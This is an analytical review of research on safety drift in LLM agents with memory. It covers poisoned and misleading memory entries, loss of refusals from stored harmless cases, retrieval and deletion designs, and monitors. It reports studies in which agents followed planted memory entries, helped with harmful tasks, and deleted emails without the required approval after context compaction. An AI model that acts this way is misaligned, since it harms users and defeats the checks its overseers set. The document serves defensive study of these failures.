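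The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of responses that show the risky behaviour, which can mean only failing to warn the user. Most of these requests don't call for a refusal. The table shows the average ASR for nine models, both as the paper reports it and as calculated from its results for individual models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, reported average | 75.9 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
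| No feedback, from individual models | 75.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Biased feedback, reported average | 71.6 | 84.9 | 87.8 |
| Biased feedback, from individual models | 75.4 | 84.9 | 87.8 |

The discrepancies make the rise under biased feedback look steeper than it was. The requests also change from round to round, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean the memory has become worse. It is fairer to compare the same rounds with and without feedback, which shows that biased feedback added about 5 percentage points in the second round and 8 in the third.

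Three models also answered the advice requests without memory. With the contaminated memory, their average ASR was 39 points higher in the first round but only 24 points higher in the third. The misleading entries had their full effect in the first round, and the agents' own stored answers didn't add to it.

On the tool tasks, the two models tested both with and without memory did about as badly either way. Their ASR without memory rose from about 78% in the first round to 89% in the third, so the later tasks were probably harder. The high ASR on these tasks is therefore weak evidence against memory.

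The researchers tried a safety prompt that told the model to evaluate retrieved content critically and reject unsafe advice, then added a tool that let the agent correct a misleading entry before answering. In the first round, the safety prompt lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on advice requests from 76% to 56%, and adding the correction tool lowered it to 38%. On tool tasks, the same steps lowered it only from 76% to 72% and then to 69%.

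The correction tool may account for only part of the improvement in advice, because agents answering those requests also had a web search tool. They didn't have web search for the tool tasks, where the improvement was much smaller. Agents also have to recognise which entries need correcting, and most models became worse at that over the three rounds.

With A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system, the correction tool raised first-round ASR on the tool tasks. Qwen3-32B's rose from 60% without either remedy to 74% with the correction tool, and the other model tested there had a similar rise. The agents may have rewritten their memories badly, but the results don't show whether this was the cause.

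### Is a missing condition noise?

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* reports that the attack success rate rose for agents that stored their executions of harmful tasks but no refusals. This is the most direct evidence that noise contributes to safety drift. A judge that checked for harm would have rejected those cases. The customer service agent that collapsed at round 60 had also just received a high rating for an unreasonable refund.

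But agents also became less safe with memories built only from harmless tasks. Those memories contained some noise, because a model judged which runs had succeeded and must have made some mistakes. Still, a faulty procedure for buying cat food is unlikely to make a model more willing to help with fraud. Researchers could check this by rebuilding such a memory from runs with verified results and measuring refusals again. Until then, the best reading is that noise makes the drift worse but isn't necessary for it.

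That conclusion depends on what counts as noise. The newsletter lesson, to use whatever sender name the user gives, has no errors but omits a condition. If such omissions count as noise, noise might explain much of the lost safety, because the harmless lessons that misled agents were often sound advice applied in the wrong situation.

Wrong cases and lessons with a missing condition need different remedies. A wrong case fails even in the situation it came from, so a filter can catch it by checking the result, and deleting it loses little. A lesson with a missing condition passes that check every time. Deleting it would also lose good advice, so it is better to add the condition, so that the lesson becomes "use the sender name the user gives if it belongs to the charity or its owner has agreed." Linking each lesson to the run it came from would make the missing condition easier to find.

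The harm from raw transcripts shows that adding conditions won't prevent overbroad use. *The Memory Trap* suggests that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that the agent should ask the user before relying on a remembered preference for an irreversible action, but it tests neither idea. Asking would help when the agent has misunderstood an honest user, but the person who requests the fraudulent bank mailing would say yes.

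## Choosing how many past cases to show the model, and how

An agent reads only the few stored cases that the retriever picks for each request. A developer can change how many it reads, how different they are from one another and how the prompt introduces them, without adding or deleting a case. Near-copies can slow down the search and crowd out a refusal case, but they may do the most damage when the agent reads them, because each retrieved case also demonstrates how to respond. Three copies of a newsletter case, for example, may count as three demonstrations of sending a mailing.

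### What happens when agents retrieve more cases

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* varied the number of lessons that ReasoningBank agents retrieved from memories built only from harmless tasks. It tested GPT-4o agents on harmful web tasks and Qwen3-14B agents on hazardous household instructions. In both settings, retrieving more lessons raised the attack success rate (ASR). The household agents had a consistently higher ASR with seven or nine lessons than with one or three, and the gap persisted as the memory grew. The paper plots these results as curves without listing values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

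Nine lessons may repeat the same advice or give nine different pieces of it, and the experiment didn't separate the two. With three lessons, GPT-4o's ASR on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51%. In odds, that is a rise from 0.59 to 1.04, or a factor of about 1.21 per lesson if each contributed equally. At that rate, nine lessons would bring the ASR to roughly 77%. If all nine were copies of one lesson, and each copy raised the odds as much as a different lesson would, showing only one would lower the ASR from 77% to about 42%. If the extra copies had no effect, the ASR would already be about 42%, and removing them wouldn't change it. The actual reduction is probably between these two extremes, and some of the original rise may come from the text that introduces the lessons, which appears only once.

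The lessons do look repetitive. The paper prints four example prompts for household agents, each with three lessons. Five of the twelve lessons are about finding objects or places, and three recommend working through a task in steps. None describes a situation in which the agent should decline. Most of the overlap is between lessons in different prompts, but an agent that retrieved nine lessons at once would probably read several versions of the same advice.

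ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss each lesson before acting could add to the effect. In the example where the agent lit a candle and put it in a cabinet, it first explained why each of the three lessons applied. With nine lessons, it might write nine such explanations before starting its plan.

### Does the amount of text matter by itself?

Nine lessons also make a longer prompt than three, and researchers disagree about whether length matters. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that their file-based agents exposed more passwords when up to 20,000 tokens of developer conversations surrounded a risky note, and none of the agents flagged the danger. They attribute the increase to attention dilution, in which safety-related instructions lose influence as the memory grows. But when Zhao and colleagues padded the instructions to test the effect of length, the ASR barely changed.

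The amounts of text were very different, though. The household lessons in the printed example run to about 150 words, and the padding matched the lessons' average length. Twenty thousand tokens is roughly 15,000 words, about a hundred times as much. The tasks also differed. Zhao and colleagues' agents received an openly harmful request at the end of the prompt, where it is hard to miss. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' agents received an innocent request and had to notice a problem in one note among many. Long text could easily hide such a note without hiding a harmful request.

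The content of the developer conversations may also have done harm. They covered configurations, services and environment variables, which are all closely related to passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that reading so much of this makes handling credentials seem routine, an effect they call context normalisation. Their experiment increased length and this kind of content together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

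Takehi and colleagues offer further evidence for dilution in models that read images and use tools. They looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused without tools. With tools available, the model almost always refused if it called none, and refused less often the more it called. But a model that immediately recognises a harmful request has no reason to call a tool. The number of calls may therefore result from the decision to help rather than cause it.

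The password experiment lacks a control that surrounds the same note with 20,000 tokens on an unrelated subject, such as gardening. For retrieved lessons, the following four conditions would separate the effect of length from the effects of repetition and new advice.

| What the model reads | Length | What a rise in ASR over the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| Three lessons | Short | |
| Three lessons and neutral text | Long | Length matters |
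| The same three lessons, three times each | Long | Repetition matters |
| Nine different lessons | Long | New advice matters more than repeated advice |

Until someone runs this comparison, the evidence supports retrieving fewer lessons but doesn't show why it helps.

### How the design of the memory affects what it returns

Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs on office email and named four in which violations rose especially fast. One, long-term memory, ranks all stored records by their similarity in meaning to the request. MemTree arranges records in a tree of summaries, Self-Controlled Memory stores a summary with each record, and Generative Agents weighs similarity, recency and importance. Violations stayed roughly flat with short-term memory, which returns the last few records regardless of the request.

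The researchers attribute the differences to broad search by meaning and to summaries. Summaries can introduce claims that no original record contains. In one example, two emails listed severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The memory condensed them into a range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

They scored each design on a scale from 0 to 1, using its code and retrieval logs but not its safety results.

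| Design | Search by meaning | Preference for recent records | Summaries returned | Named as rising fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| MemTree | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Self-Controlled | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Generative Agents | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Yes |
| MemoryBank | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 | No |
| MemGPT | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| Full (returns everything) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | No |
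| Short-term | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | No, flat |

These scores support the explanation based on search better than the one based on summaries. All four fast-rising designs score at least 0.7 on search by meaning. On summaries they range from 0 to 0.8, much like the rest. Long-term memory returns no summaries, and Generative Agents, which the researchers cite as a design that often returns them, scores only 0.15. But the eight designs differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single feature.

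Limiting memory to recent records may prevent leaks better than it preserves refusals. It prevents leaks because the agent can no longer retrieve old records. But agents can stop refusing harmful requests after only a few harmless tasks, and this memory always shows the model the latest few. If the charity's agent has spent the week on newsletters, it will read records of that work before deciding on the fraudulent bank mailing. It will also be unable to retrieve a refusal from last month, or most of the useful experience that justified having a memory.

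### Fewer and more varied cases

The simplest change is to retrieve one or three lessons instead of seven or nine. Zhao and colleagues measured only harm in their comparison, so a developer would also need to check how much ordinary performance drops.

Making the cases more varied is a separate choice. Search engines often use a rule called maximal marginal relevance, which penalises a result for resembling one already chosen:

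score = λ × (similarity to the request) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest case already chosen).

The weight λ sets how much relevance counts relative to variety. Suppose the retriever has already picked one newsletter for the bank mailing and is choosing a second case. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to the request | Similarity to the first newsletter | Score with λ = 0.7 | Score with λ = 0.5 |
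|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another newsletter | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Refused bank mailing | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Hall booking | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Ranking by similarity alone would pick another newsletter. With λ at 0.7, the refusal is picked by a narrow margin. With λ at 0.5, the hall booking is picked because it is the most different, although it is useless for this request. The rule rewards any kind of difference, so it picks a refusal only by chance. In a memory with no refusals, it would retrieve a wider range of completed jobs.

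### A reserved place for a refusal

A more direct method is to reserve one of the three places for the most relevant refusal case. In the earlier example with 3 refusal cases and 30 lookalikes, ordinary retrieval returned no refusal cases 74% of the time. Reserving a place would ensure that the model always sees one, which would raise the overall refusal rate from 76.5% to 95%.

*MemEvoBench* describes a problem it calls "success-only recall", in which memories record only the good outcomes of risky behaviour, such as gains from high-leverage investments with no mention of losses. Agents that read these memories can underestimate the risk. Including a refusal case might correct this by adding the missing kind of outcome, although the benchmark doesn't test this remedy.

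The place reserved for a past refusal should stay empty when no refusal is similar enough to the request. Otherwise the agent would see a refused fraud case even when sending a newsletter, and might start declining legitimate work. Even a good similarity threshold will make mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes do depends on how common harmful requests are.

Suppose a refusal case appears for 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and makes the agent wrongly decline 2% of the harmless requests for which it appears. Among 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, the reserved place would stop about 32 more harmful requests and block about 20 harmless ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 were harmful, it would stop one or two and still block about 20. The charity might accept that trade-off for bulk mailings, where a single fraud could reach thousands of people, but not for booking halls.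 It could therefore reserve the place only when the requested action could do serious harm.

### Telling the model how to treat its memories

Shao and colleagues changed only the text around the memories. They told the coding agent SE-Agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently based on the current context. Its refusal rate, which had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, rose to 66.9%, and the ASR fell from 20.6% to 13.1%.

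Memory had reduced the agent's refusals from 159 to 87 of the 160 malicious requests. The wording raised them to 107, recovering 20 of the 72 lost refusals, or 28%. It also prevented 12 of the 32 successful attacks that memory had added. In the handwritten cases, where past ratings favoured a bad decision, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. No model behaved unsafely in those cases without memory, so the wording again removed about 28% of the unsafe behaviour that memory had added.

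These two sentences of text produced a useful gain, but most of the damage remained. ReasoningBank's prompt already lets the agent use a lesson when it judges the lesson relevant, and agents with that prompt still became less safe. Permission to ignore a memory may therefore matter less than the instruction to make a fresh decision. Testing each sentence separately would show which one helps.

### Repeating the request before the decision

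Takehi and colleagues tested another change that requires few extra resources. After an agent that had used at least one tool gave its final answer, they discarded that answer, showed the model the original question and image again, and asked for a new answer with tools switched off. The added text didn't mention safety. This reduced failures to refuse by an average of 7.6% across all models and benchmarks.

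The paper doesn't specify whether the 7.6% drop is in percentage points or relative, but its other results suggest it is relative. The failure rate averaged 32.3% across the 11 models without tools and 38.0% with them. A drop of 7.6 points would lower it to 30.4%, below the rate without tools, yet the researchers describe the remedy as partial. A relative drop of 7.6% would lower it to about 35.1%, undoing roughly half of the increase.

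Some of the benefit may come from the second attempt itself. A model that has already drafted a harmful answer gets another chance to refuse, and it can no longer call tools. Asking for a second answer without repeating the request would show how much the repetition contributes.

In Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the request already came after the retrieved lessons, and agents still did more harm, so moving the request to the end of the first prompt probably won't be enough. Repeating it later, when the agent has read several screens and is about to act, could help more. The charity's agent would need to see the request again before it pressed send, because a sent email, unlike a draft answer, can't be taken back.

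Another finding by Takehi and colleagues is a reason to try having the agent decide whether a request is acceptable before it considers how past lessons might help. When a model refused both with and without tools, about 19% of its refusals without tools began by describing the image, compared with 52% with tools. In ReasoningBank, the agent is likewise told to begin by discussing its lessons. None of these papers tested having the agent decide first.

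### Keeping a case in store but out of the answer

In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) separate what an agent stores from what it uses. Their system keeps every observation in an archive. For each question, a language model reads the archive and selects a small set of relevant facts. If a person has changed jobs, the model leaves the old employer out when answering a question about the present, but can still find it if a later question is about the past.

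They tested this with GPT-5.6-Luna on 264 questions about conversations, updated facts and chains of facts. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Version | Conversations | Updated facts | Chains of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9 | 93.6 | 74.0 |
| Outdated facts stay in use | 68.6 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| Facts selected before seeing the question | 77.9 | 82.1 | 56.0 |

The result for facts selected in advance is relevant to distilled cases. When an agent condenses a newsletter job, the fact that the charity was mailing its own members in its own name seems unimportant until someone asks for a mailing in a bank's name. Keeping the full record and condensing it after the request arrives would give the model a chance to notice that this fact matters.

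The rule for leaving facts out doesn't transfer as easily. Li and Li's system excludes an old fact when a newer one replaces it, but nothing has replaced the newsletter procedure, which is still correct for newsletters. A model that selects relevant experience would probably include it for the bank mailing too. To protect refusals, the model would have to select cases based on whether the agent has the right to do the task. None of the paper's experiments tests this.

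### Repairing a case when the agent retrieves it

A system can also rewrite a risky case before the model reads it. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor to estimate the risk that a retrieved case will help an attack succeed and the risk that it will stop the agent from completing a legitimate task. The predictor uses the case, the run it came from, the files that run read or changed, and the current task. If either risk is above a threshold, a language model rewrites the case and the predictor checks it again. If the case is still too risky after several attempts, the system withholds it.

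To train the predictor, they restore an agent to the same point in a task and run it twice, once with the original case and once with its advice neutralised. If the attack succeeds only with the original, they label that case as an attack risk. This is much better evidence than a judgement based on the case's text.

In tests with three kinds of attack on three benchmarks, the system lowered the attack success rate by 26 to 59 percentage points and raised success on legitimate tasks by 22 to 46 points. In one setting, the attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 10.9%, while task success rose from 33.1% to 69.5%. The checks added an average of 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens per task.

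At a threshold of zero, the system withheld every case, so no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks. The best thresholds for task success were between 0.076 and 0.093, where agents completed 64% to 67% of tasks and 13% to 19% of attacks succeeded.

False alarms would be common in an ordinary memory. At a setting that flagged 10% of the safe cases, the predictor caught 69% to 76% of the risky ones. If only one retrieved case in a hundred were risky, about 14 of every 15 flagged cases would be safe. A false alarm leads first to a rewrite, so the agent doesn't necessarily lose the whole case, but the rewrite could remove useful advice.

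All these attacks used deliberately corrupted memories. The charity's newsletters contain no attack, and as *The Memory Trap* points out, memories from harmless interactions contain nothing for a malicious-content filter to detect. The training method could still work. A developer could run the fraudulent bank mailing several times with a newsletter case and several times with a neutralised version of it, then label the case as risky for that request if the agent refuses less often with the original. The predictor would then learn which combinations of case and request make the agent less likely to refuse.

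### Answering without memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose a monitor that checks retrieved records before the model writes anything. It compares the people and details in the request with those in each record, and uses similarity scores and the age of the records. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspicious records, answer without memory, or send the request for verification.

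The monitor's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the university registrar. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, were 0.692 and 0.573. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it follows from the other two:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

By this calculation, about 54% of the alarms at the medical practice and 40% of those at the registrar were correct, so roughly half were false. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs. The true share of false alarms may be higher. In the human check, only 62% of the memory-induced violations that the judge flagged at the medical practice were real, and only 29% at the registrar. If the monitor's correct alarms include judge errors at the same rates, only about a third of its alarms at the practice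 and an eighth at the registrar were for real violations.

A false alarm does little damage if the agent can do the task without memory. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent usually failed when every case was withheld. Violations are rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

The monitor might detect the problem with the bank mailing because the request names a bank and the newsletters name the charity. But Agent Workflow Memory replaces names with placeholders, so the monitor would have nothing to compare. The monitor also learned mostly to predict leaks and unauthorised commitments, so a developer would need to retrain it on lost refusals.

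A simpler option is to ask the agent without its memory whether it would accept the request, and retrieve cases only if it would. In the charity's invented test, the agent with memory complied with 21 of 200 harmful requests, but without memory it had declined 14 of those 21. If the agent's decisions were consistent, checking first would reduce the number of harmful requests it complied with from 21 to seven.

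This check requires an extra model call and can't catch requests that the agent would accept even without memory. It would also reject some requests that only memory can justify, such as the joint invitation that a local bank had approved. A person could review those.

### How far redundancy explains the drift

In the experiments with harmless tasks, agents lost much of their safety while their memories still held few cases, too few to include many near-copies. Redundancy across the whole memory is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this loss.

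Redundancy among the cases an agent reads together is a better candidate. It could explain why nine lessons did more harm than three, but so could longer prompts or more advice.

Showing only one case from each group of near-copies helps most clearly when the memory already contains refusals. The 30 lookalike newsletters would take up one place instead of three, leaving room for a refusal. This would not help an agent that had never stored a refusal.

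## Choosing what to forget

An agent that stores a case after every task must eventually delete some, because a large memory takes up space and can make the agent's work worse. Deletion also changes which cases the retriever can pick. It could protect refusals by removing newsletter cases that the retriever would otherwise pick over a refusal case, or weaken them by removing a refusal case that the agent hasn't needed for a year.

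### The utility problem

In older AI systems, searching through stored knowledge could take more effort than the knowledge saved. Researchers called this the utility problem, and the swamping problem is its form in case-based reasoning. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, discuss a formula that Minton published in 1990 for deciding what to delete:

utility = application frequency × average saving − matching cost.

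The application frequency is how often the system uses a piece of knowledge, the average saving is the effort each use saves, and the matching cost is the effort of checking whether the knowledge applies. The system deletes any piece of knowledge with negative utility. Minton's planning program, Prodigy/EBL, became substantially more efficient this way.

Suppose a newsletter case has a matching cost of 5, and the agent has used it 40 times, saving 2 units of effort each time. Its utility is 40 × 2 − 5 = 75. A refusal case with the same matching cost and saving per use, but only one use, has a utility of 1 × 2 − 5 = −3, so the system deletes it. The refusal case would need three uses to reach a positive score, which would take about 3,000 requests if one in a thousand is fraudulent.

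The formula undervalues the refusal case because it counts only effort. Declining a fraudulent mailing saves hardly any work, but it prevents harm. If the developer valued preventing that harm at 500 units, the case would have a utility of 495 and would stay in memory. The 500 units would be a judgement, though, and should count only when the case changed the agent's decision, because a case prevents no harm if the model would have declined anyway.

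Agents also have a utility problem. *Hippo* (2026) reports that as memory grew, existing systems first improved, then did worse than an agent with no memory. The problems it describes are flawed, duplicate and conflicting lessons, not slow searches.

### Deleting cases without losing competence

Minton's planner could solve every problem from first principles, so deleting a learned rule only made it slower. Smyth and Keane point out that a pure case-based system has no other way to solve problems. If it deletes the wrong case, some problems become permanently unsolvable.

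To find out which cases are safe to delete, they look at coverage and at reachability, which is the set of cases that can solve a given problem. Nobody can list every future problem, so they use the stored cases as a sample:

Coverage(c) = the stored cases whose problems c can solve

Reachable(c) = the stored cases that can solve the problem of c

This gives four kinds of case.

- A pivotal case has a problem that no other stored case can solve. Deleting it always reduces competence.
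- An auxiliary case is one whose whole coverage lies within the larger coverage of another case. Deleting it costs only efficiency.
- Support cases form a group with identical coverage. Any of them can go as long as one stays.
- A spanning case links areas that other cases already cover. It becomes necessary only if the system deletes one of those others.

Footprint deletion removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and removes pivotal cases only when no other cases are left. A variant, footprint-utility deletion, uses Minton's formula to choose among cases of the same kind.

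They tested both methods on a program that valued houses. Its 50 starting cases could solve all 160 test problems. The program learned new cases as it worked through the problems, but it could hold only 75, so once it was full it had to delete a case for each one it added. Competence stayed at 100% under both footprint policies. It fell to 86% when the program deleted cases at random and to 80% when it used Minton's formula alone. Pivotal cases tend to be isolated and needed for few problems, so a formula that favors frequently used cases is likely to delete them.

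This test was easy for the footprint policies because the original 50 cases were already enough to solve every problem. Even 27 of them would have been enough, made up of 20 pivotal cases and one from each of seven support groups. A harder test varied the limit on stored cases. With room for just over 25 cases, the footprint policies still solved about 90% of the problems, while the other two policies solved about 60%.

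### Condensing near-copies

Hart's condensing rule of 1968 is a simpler way to remove duplicates. It starts with a single case and goes through the rest, adding a case only if the ones kept so far would give the wrong answer for it. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing.

*Remembering Why to Remember* (Leake and Wilson, 2000) applied the rule to a route planner with 1,000 stored routes and kept 262 on average. Sorting the routes first by how much each contributed to coverage reduced this to 204. The planner then had to do slightly more work to adapt a stored route to a new trip, so the smallest memory wasn't the most efficient.

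If the charity labelled its cases "declined" or "carried out", condensing would reduce the forty newsletters and the refused bank mailing to two cases. It would keep one newsletter, which is enough to label the other 39 correctly, and the refusal, which that newsletter would mislabel. The 1972 editing rule would delete the refusal because it disagrees with its neighbours. Condensing also keeps mistakes, because their labels differ from their neighbours' too.

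### Is a refusal case pivotal?

As with adding cases by coverage, how deletion treats the refused bank mailing depends on whether declining counts as a solution. If it does, the mailing is a pivotal case, because it is isolated and no newsletter provides its solution. Otherwise it is auxiliary, and footprint deletion removes it first.

If declining counts as the right answer, footprint deletion could help a great deal. The memory in the earlier example holds 3 refusal cases and 30 lookalike newsletters, all equally similar to a new harmful request. If the newsletters form one support group and the refusals another, the method deletes 27 newsletters before it deletes any refusals. With three of each left, the chance that all three retrieved cases are newsletters falls from 74% to 5%. Under the earlier assumptions about how each kind of case affects the agent, its refusal rate would rise from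 76.5% to about 94%.

The method also relies on the representativeness assumption that stored cases resemble future problems. Smyth and Keane acknowledge that their policy becomes less effective when this is false. Leake and Wilson add that the policy assumes a uniform distribution of problems, in which every kind is equally common.

Neither assumption suits rare harmful requests. Suppose there are ten kinds of harmful request and the charity's agent has met two. The calculation leaves out the other eight, and every stored case covers at least itself, so the memory appears to cover everything. The method might then delete a second bank refusal that would have been the closest match for a future request to impersonate the tax office. A developer could reduce this risk by writing a list of harmful requests and measuring coverage on those too. The list would have to be separate from the probe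 set, or the later safety test would make the policy look better than it is.

### What the agent refuses without any cases

A language model with an empty memory still refuses many harmful requests. This makes an agent more like Minton's planner than a classical case-based system, which can't answer at all without cases. Deleting the agent's whole memory should restore its original refusal rate, since the weights never changed. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about skills, which remain in the weights when the memory shrinks.

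Deleting execution cases might therefore restore refusals even if the agent has never stored a refusal. But deleting only some of them may achieve little, because the agent reads only a few cases at a time. If a developer cuts a memory from 800 execution cases to 100, the retriever will still find three for every request. The cut would help only if it let a refusal case into those three, or if the retriever required a minimum similarity and no remaining case met it. In the second situation, the agent would also lose the experience that made it better at its work.

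The weights don't contain every refusal either. Some evidence comes from compaction, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space. *Governance Decay* (2026) gave seven models rules to follow, and none broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for policies specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for safety norms that the models had learned in training. In a separate check on five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped the rule.

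In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaning up an inbox needed approval before deleting emails. It never deleted any without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but did in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary. Repeating the rule reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so putting a lost rule back doesn't always fully restore the behaviour.

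The effect is less clear in ordinary coding conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that agents broke 7 of 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 rules that the summary had kept (19%). Chance could easily explain this difference.

If deleting a case works like dropping a rule from a summary, the charity's agent would usually keep refusing to help with bank fraud after losing its refusal case. It would be much more likely to forget a local rule, such as never sending members' addresses to a sponsor. The case that records such a rule is pivotal in nearly the original sense, because the agent has no other source for the answer. A developer could avoid the problem by putting the rule in the system prompt, where no deletion policy applies.

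### Deleting by use and by results

Xiong and colleagues tested three deletion rules on their health-records, driving and network agents. Let n(t) be the number of times the agent has retrieved a case by task t.

The periodic rule deletes cases that the agent has hardly used since an earlier task t′:

delete if n(t) − n(t′) ≤ α.

For the health-records agent, the check came every 200 tasks with α = 0, so a case needed at least one retrieval to stay in memory. For the other two agents, it came every 300 tasks with α = 1, so a case needed at least two.

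The history rule deletes cases that have led to poor results:

delete if n(t) ≥ 5 and the average score of the tasks that used the case ≤ β.

The scores come from the same evaluator used to filter what gets stored, either a strict one that checks against the true answer or a coarse one that relies on a model's judgement. With the strict evaluator, β was 0.7 for health records. The driving agent used an equivalent limit on the error in its planned paths.

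The combined rule uses both tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

| Evaluator and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Strict, periodic | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Strict, history | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
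| Strict, combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Coarse, periodic | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Coarse, history | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Coarse, combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

Deleting unused cases shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. These agents evidently did not need most of what they stored for their ordinary work.

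Deleting cases based on results improved all three agents when the evaluator knew the true answers. The deleted cases had looked relevant, but the agent's output had differed from theirs, so they were poor examples. An evaluator that often makes mistakes will also delete good cases, and with the coarse evaluator, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy by 7.6 points.

The paper's formula for the combined rule doesn't match its results. The formula multiplies the two tests, each of which gives 1 if a case fails and 0 if it passes, so it would delete only cases that fail both. That is fewer than either rule deletes alone, but the combined rule left a smaller memory than either single rule in all six comparisons. The paper's introduction also describes low use and poor results as separate grounds for deletion. The experiments therefore almost certainly deleted cases that failed either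 test, and a developer who copied the printed formula would keep far more cases than the researchers did.

None of these rules reliably keeps the charity's refusal case. Suppose one request in a thousand is fraudulent and the agent retrieves the case only for those. The chance that no fraudulent request arrives in 200 tasks is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the periodic rule would probably delete the case at its first check. If the case needed two uses in 300 tasks to be kept, the chance of deletion would be 96%. Refusal cases that the agent often retrieves for harmless newsletters would survive, and those are the most likely to cause over-refusal.

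The history rule would not apply to the case until its fifth use, which would take about 5,000 requests. An evaluator that scores task completion would then give the case an average of 0, and the rule would delete it just after it had helped to stop five frauds. An evaluator that counted correct refusals as successes would give it an average of 1, and the rule would keep it. Under the combined rule as the researchers seem to have run it, the periodic test would usually delete the refusal case before it had been used enough times for the history rule to apply.

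### Expiry by age

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes gradual decay with age and thresholds for importance as common ways for agents to forget. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, combine several such measures for a memory of facts from conversations:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × links + 0.20 × newness.

Recency halves every 90 days after the last use, and newness halves every 1,000 turns of conversation after the system stored the fact. Frequency depends on how many times the fact has been used, and links depend on how many connections it has to other facts. The system deletes anything that scores below 0.10. In one test this removed 9.8% of about 27,000 items. One measure of answer quality didn't change, but the share of answers that a model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, which could be chance.

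Under this formula, a refusal case with no links and no later uses would have a recency of about 0.06 after a year. If the agent had handled 2,000 turns in that time, its newness would be 0.25. The score would be 0.35 × 0.06 + 0.20 × 0.25, or about 0.07, and the system would delete it. A newsletter case that the agent used last week would score more than 0.3 from recency alone.

A plain age limit has a similar effect. Suppose the agent handles 100 requests a month, one in a thousand of them fraudulent, and deletes every case after six months. Even if it declined and stored every fraud, its memory would contain no refusal case about 55% of the time, though it would always contain recent newsletters. Age limits suit facts that go out of date. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office experiments, keeping only recent items in memory also kept violations low, but those violations were mostly leaks.

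Scoring importance could protect rare cases. *PRISM* (2026) scores each stored episode on how recently and often it has been used, how important it is for long-term decisions, and how much reusing it improves later tasks. It deletes episodes whose overall quality score falls below a threshold. A refusal case would score low on use and on task improvement, so whether it was kept would depend on how highly the system rated its importance.

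### Deletion by net value

Wu and colleagues try to delete cases by what they contribute, after subtracting the harm they may cause. Their system, CURATOR, is for agents on small devices with little storage. It gives each case m the score

ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m),

where V is the estimated value, H the estimated harm, λ the weight on harm and b the number of bytes. When storage is full, the cases with the lowest scores go first.

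A case's value is the product of three factors: how closely it matches recent requests, how much it helps, and how far the system has condensed it. The system measures help without knowing the right answers by checking whether the model's repeated answers agree with one another more often when it reads the case. Harm has two parts. The first is higher for very specific cases that are far from the agent's current work, and the second is higher for cases of doubtful origin, such as those from another agent or those that read like planted instructions.

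In 15 runs with a small model, this method reduced the memory from 287 to 107 kilobytes and raised average task accuracy from 52.8% to 60.5%. Keeping only recent cases in the same amount of space gave 55.6%. Results varied by about 10 points between runs, but the gain over keeping everything was consistent. The success rate of attacks with planted entries fell from 75% to zero, and rose back to 75% when the researchers removed the check on origin.

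This protection against attackers doesn't extend to a rare refusal case, which would do badly on nearly every part of the score. It matches few recent requests, which lowers its value, and it is specific and far from the agent's usual work, which raises its estimated harm. The details that make it useful also take up more bytes. The system tries to condense a case before dropping it, and condensing could remove those details.

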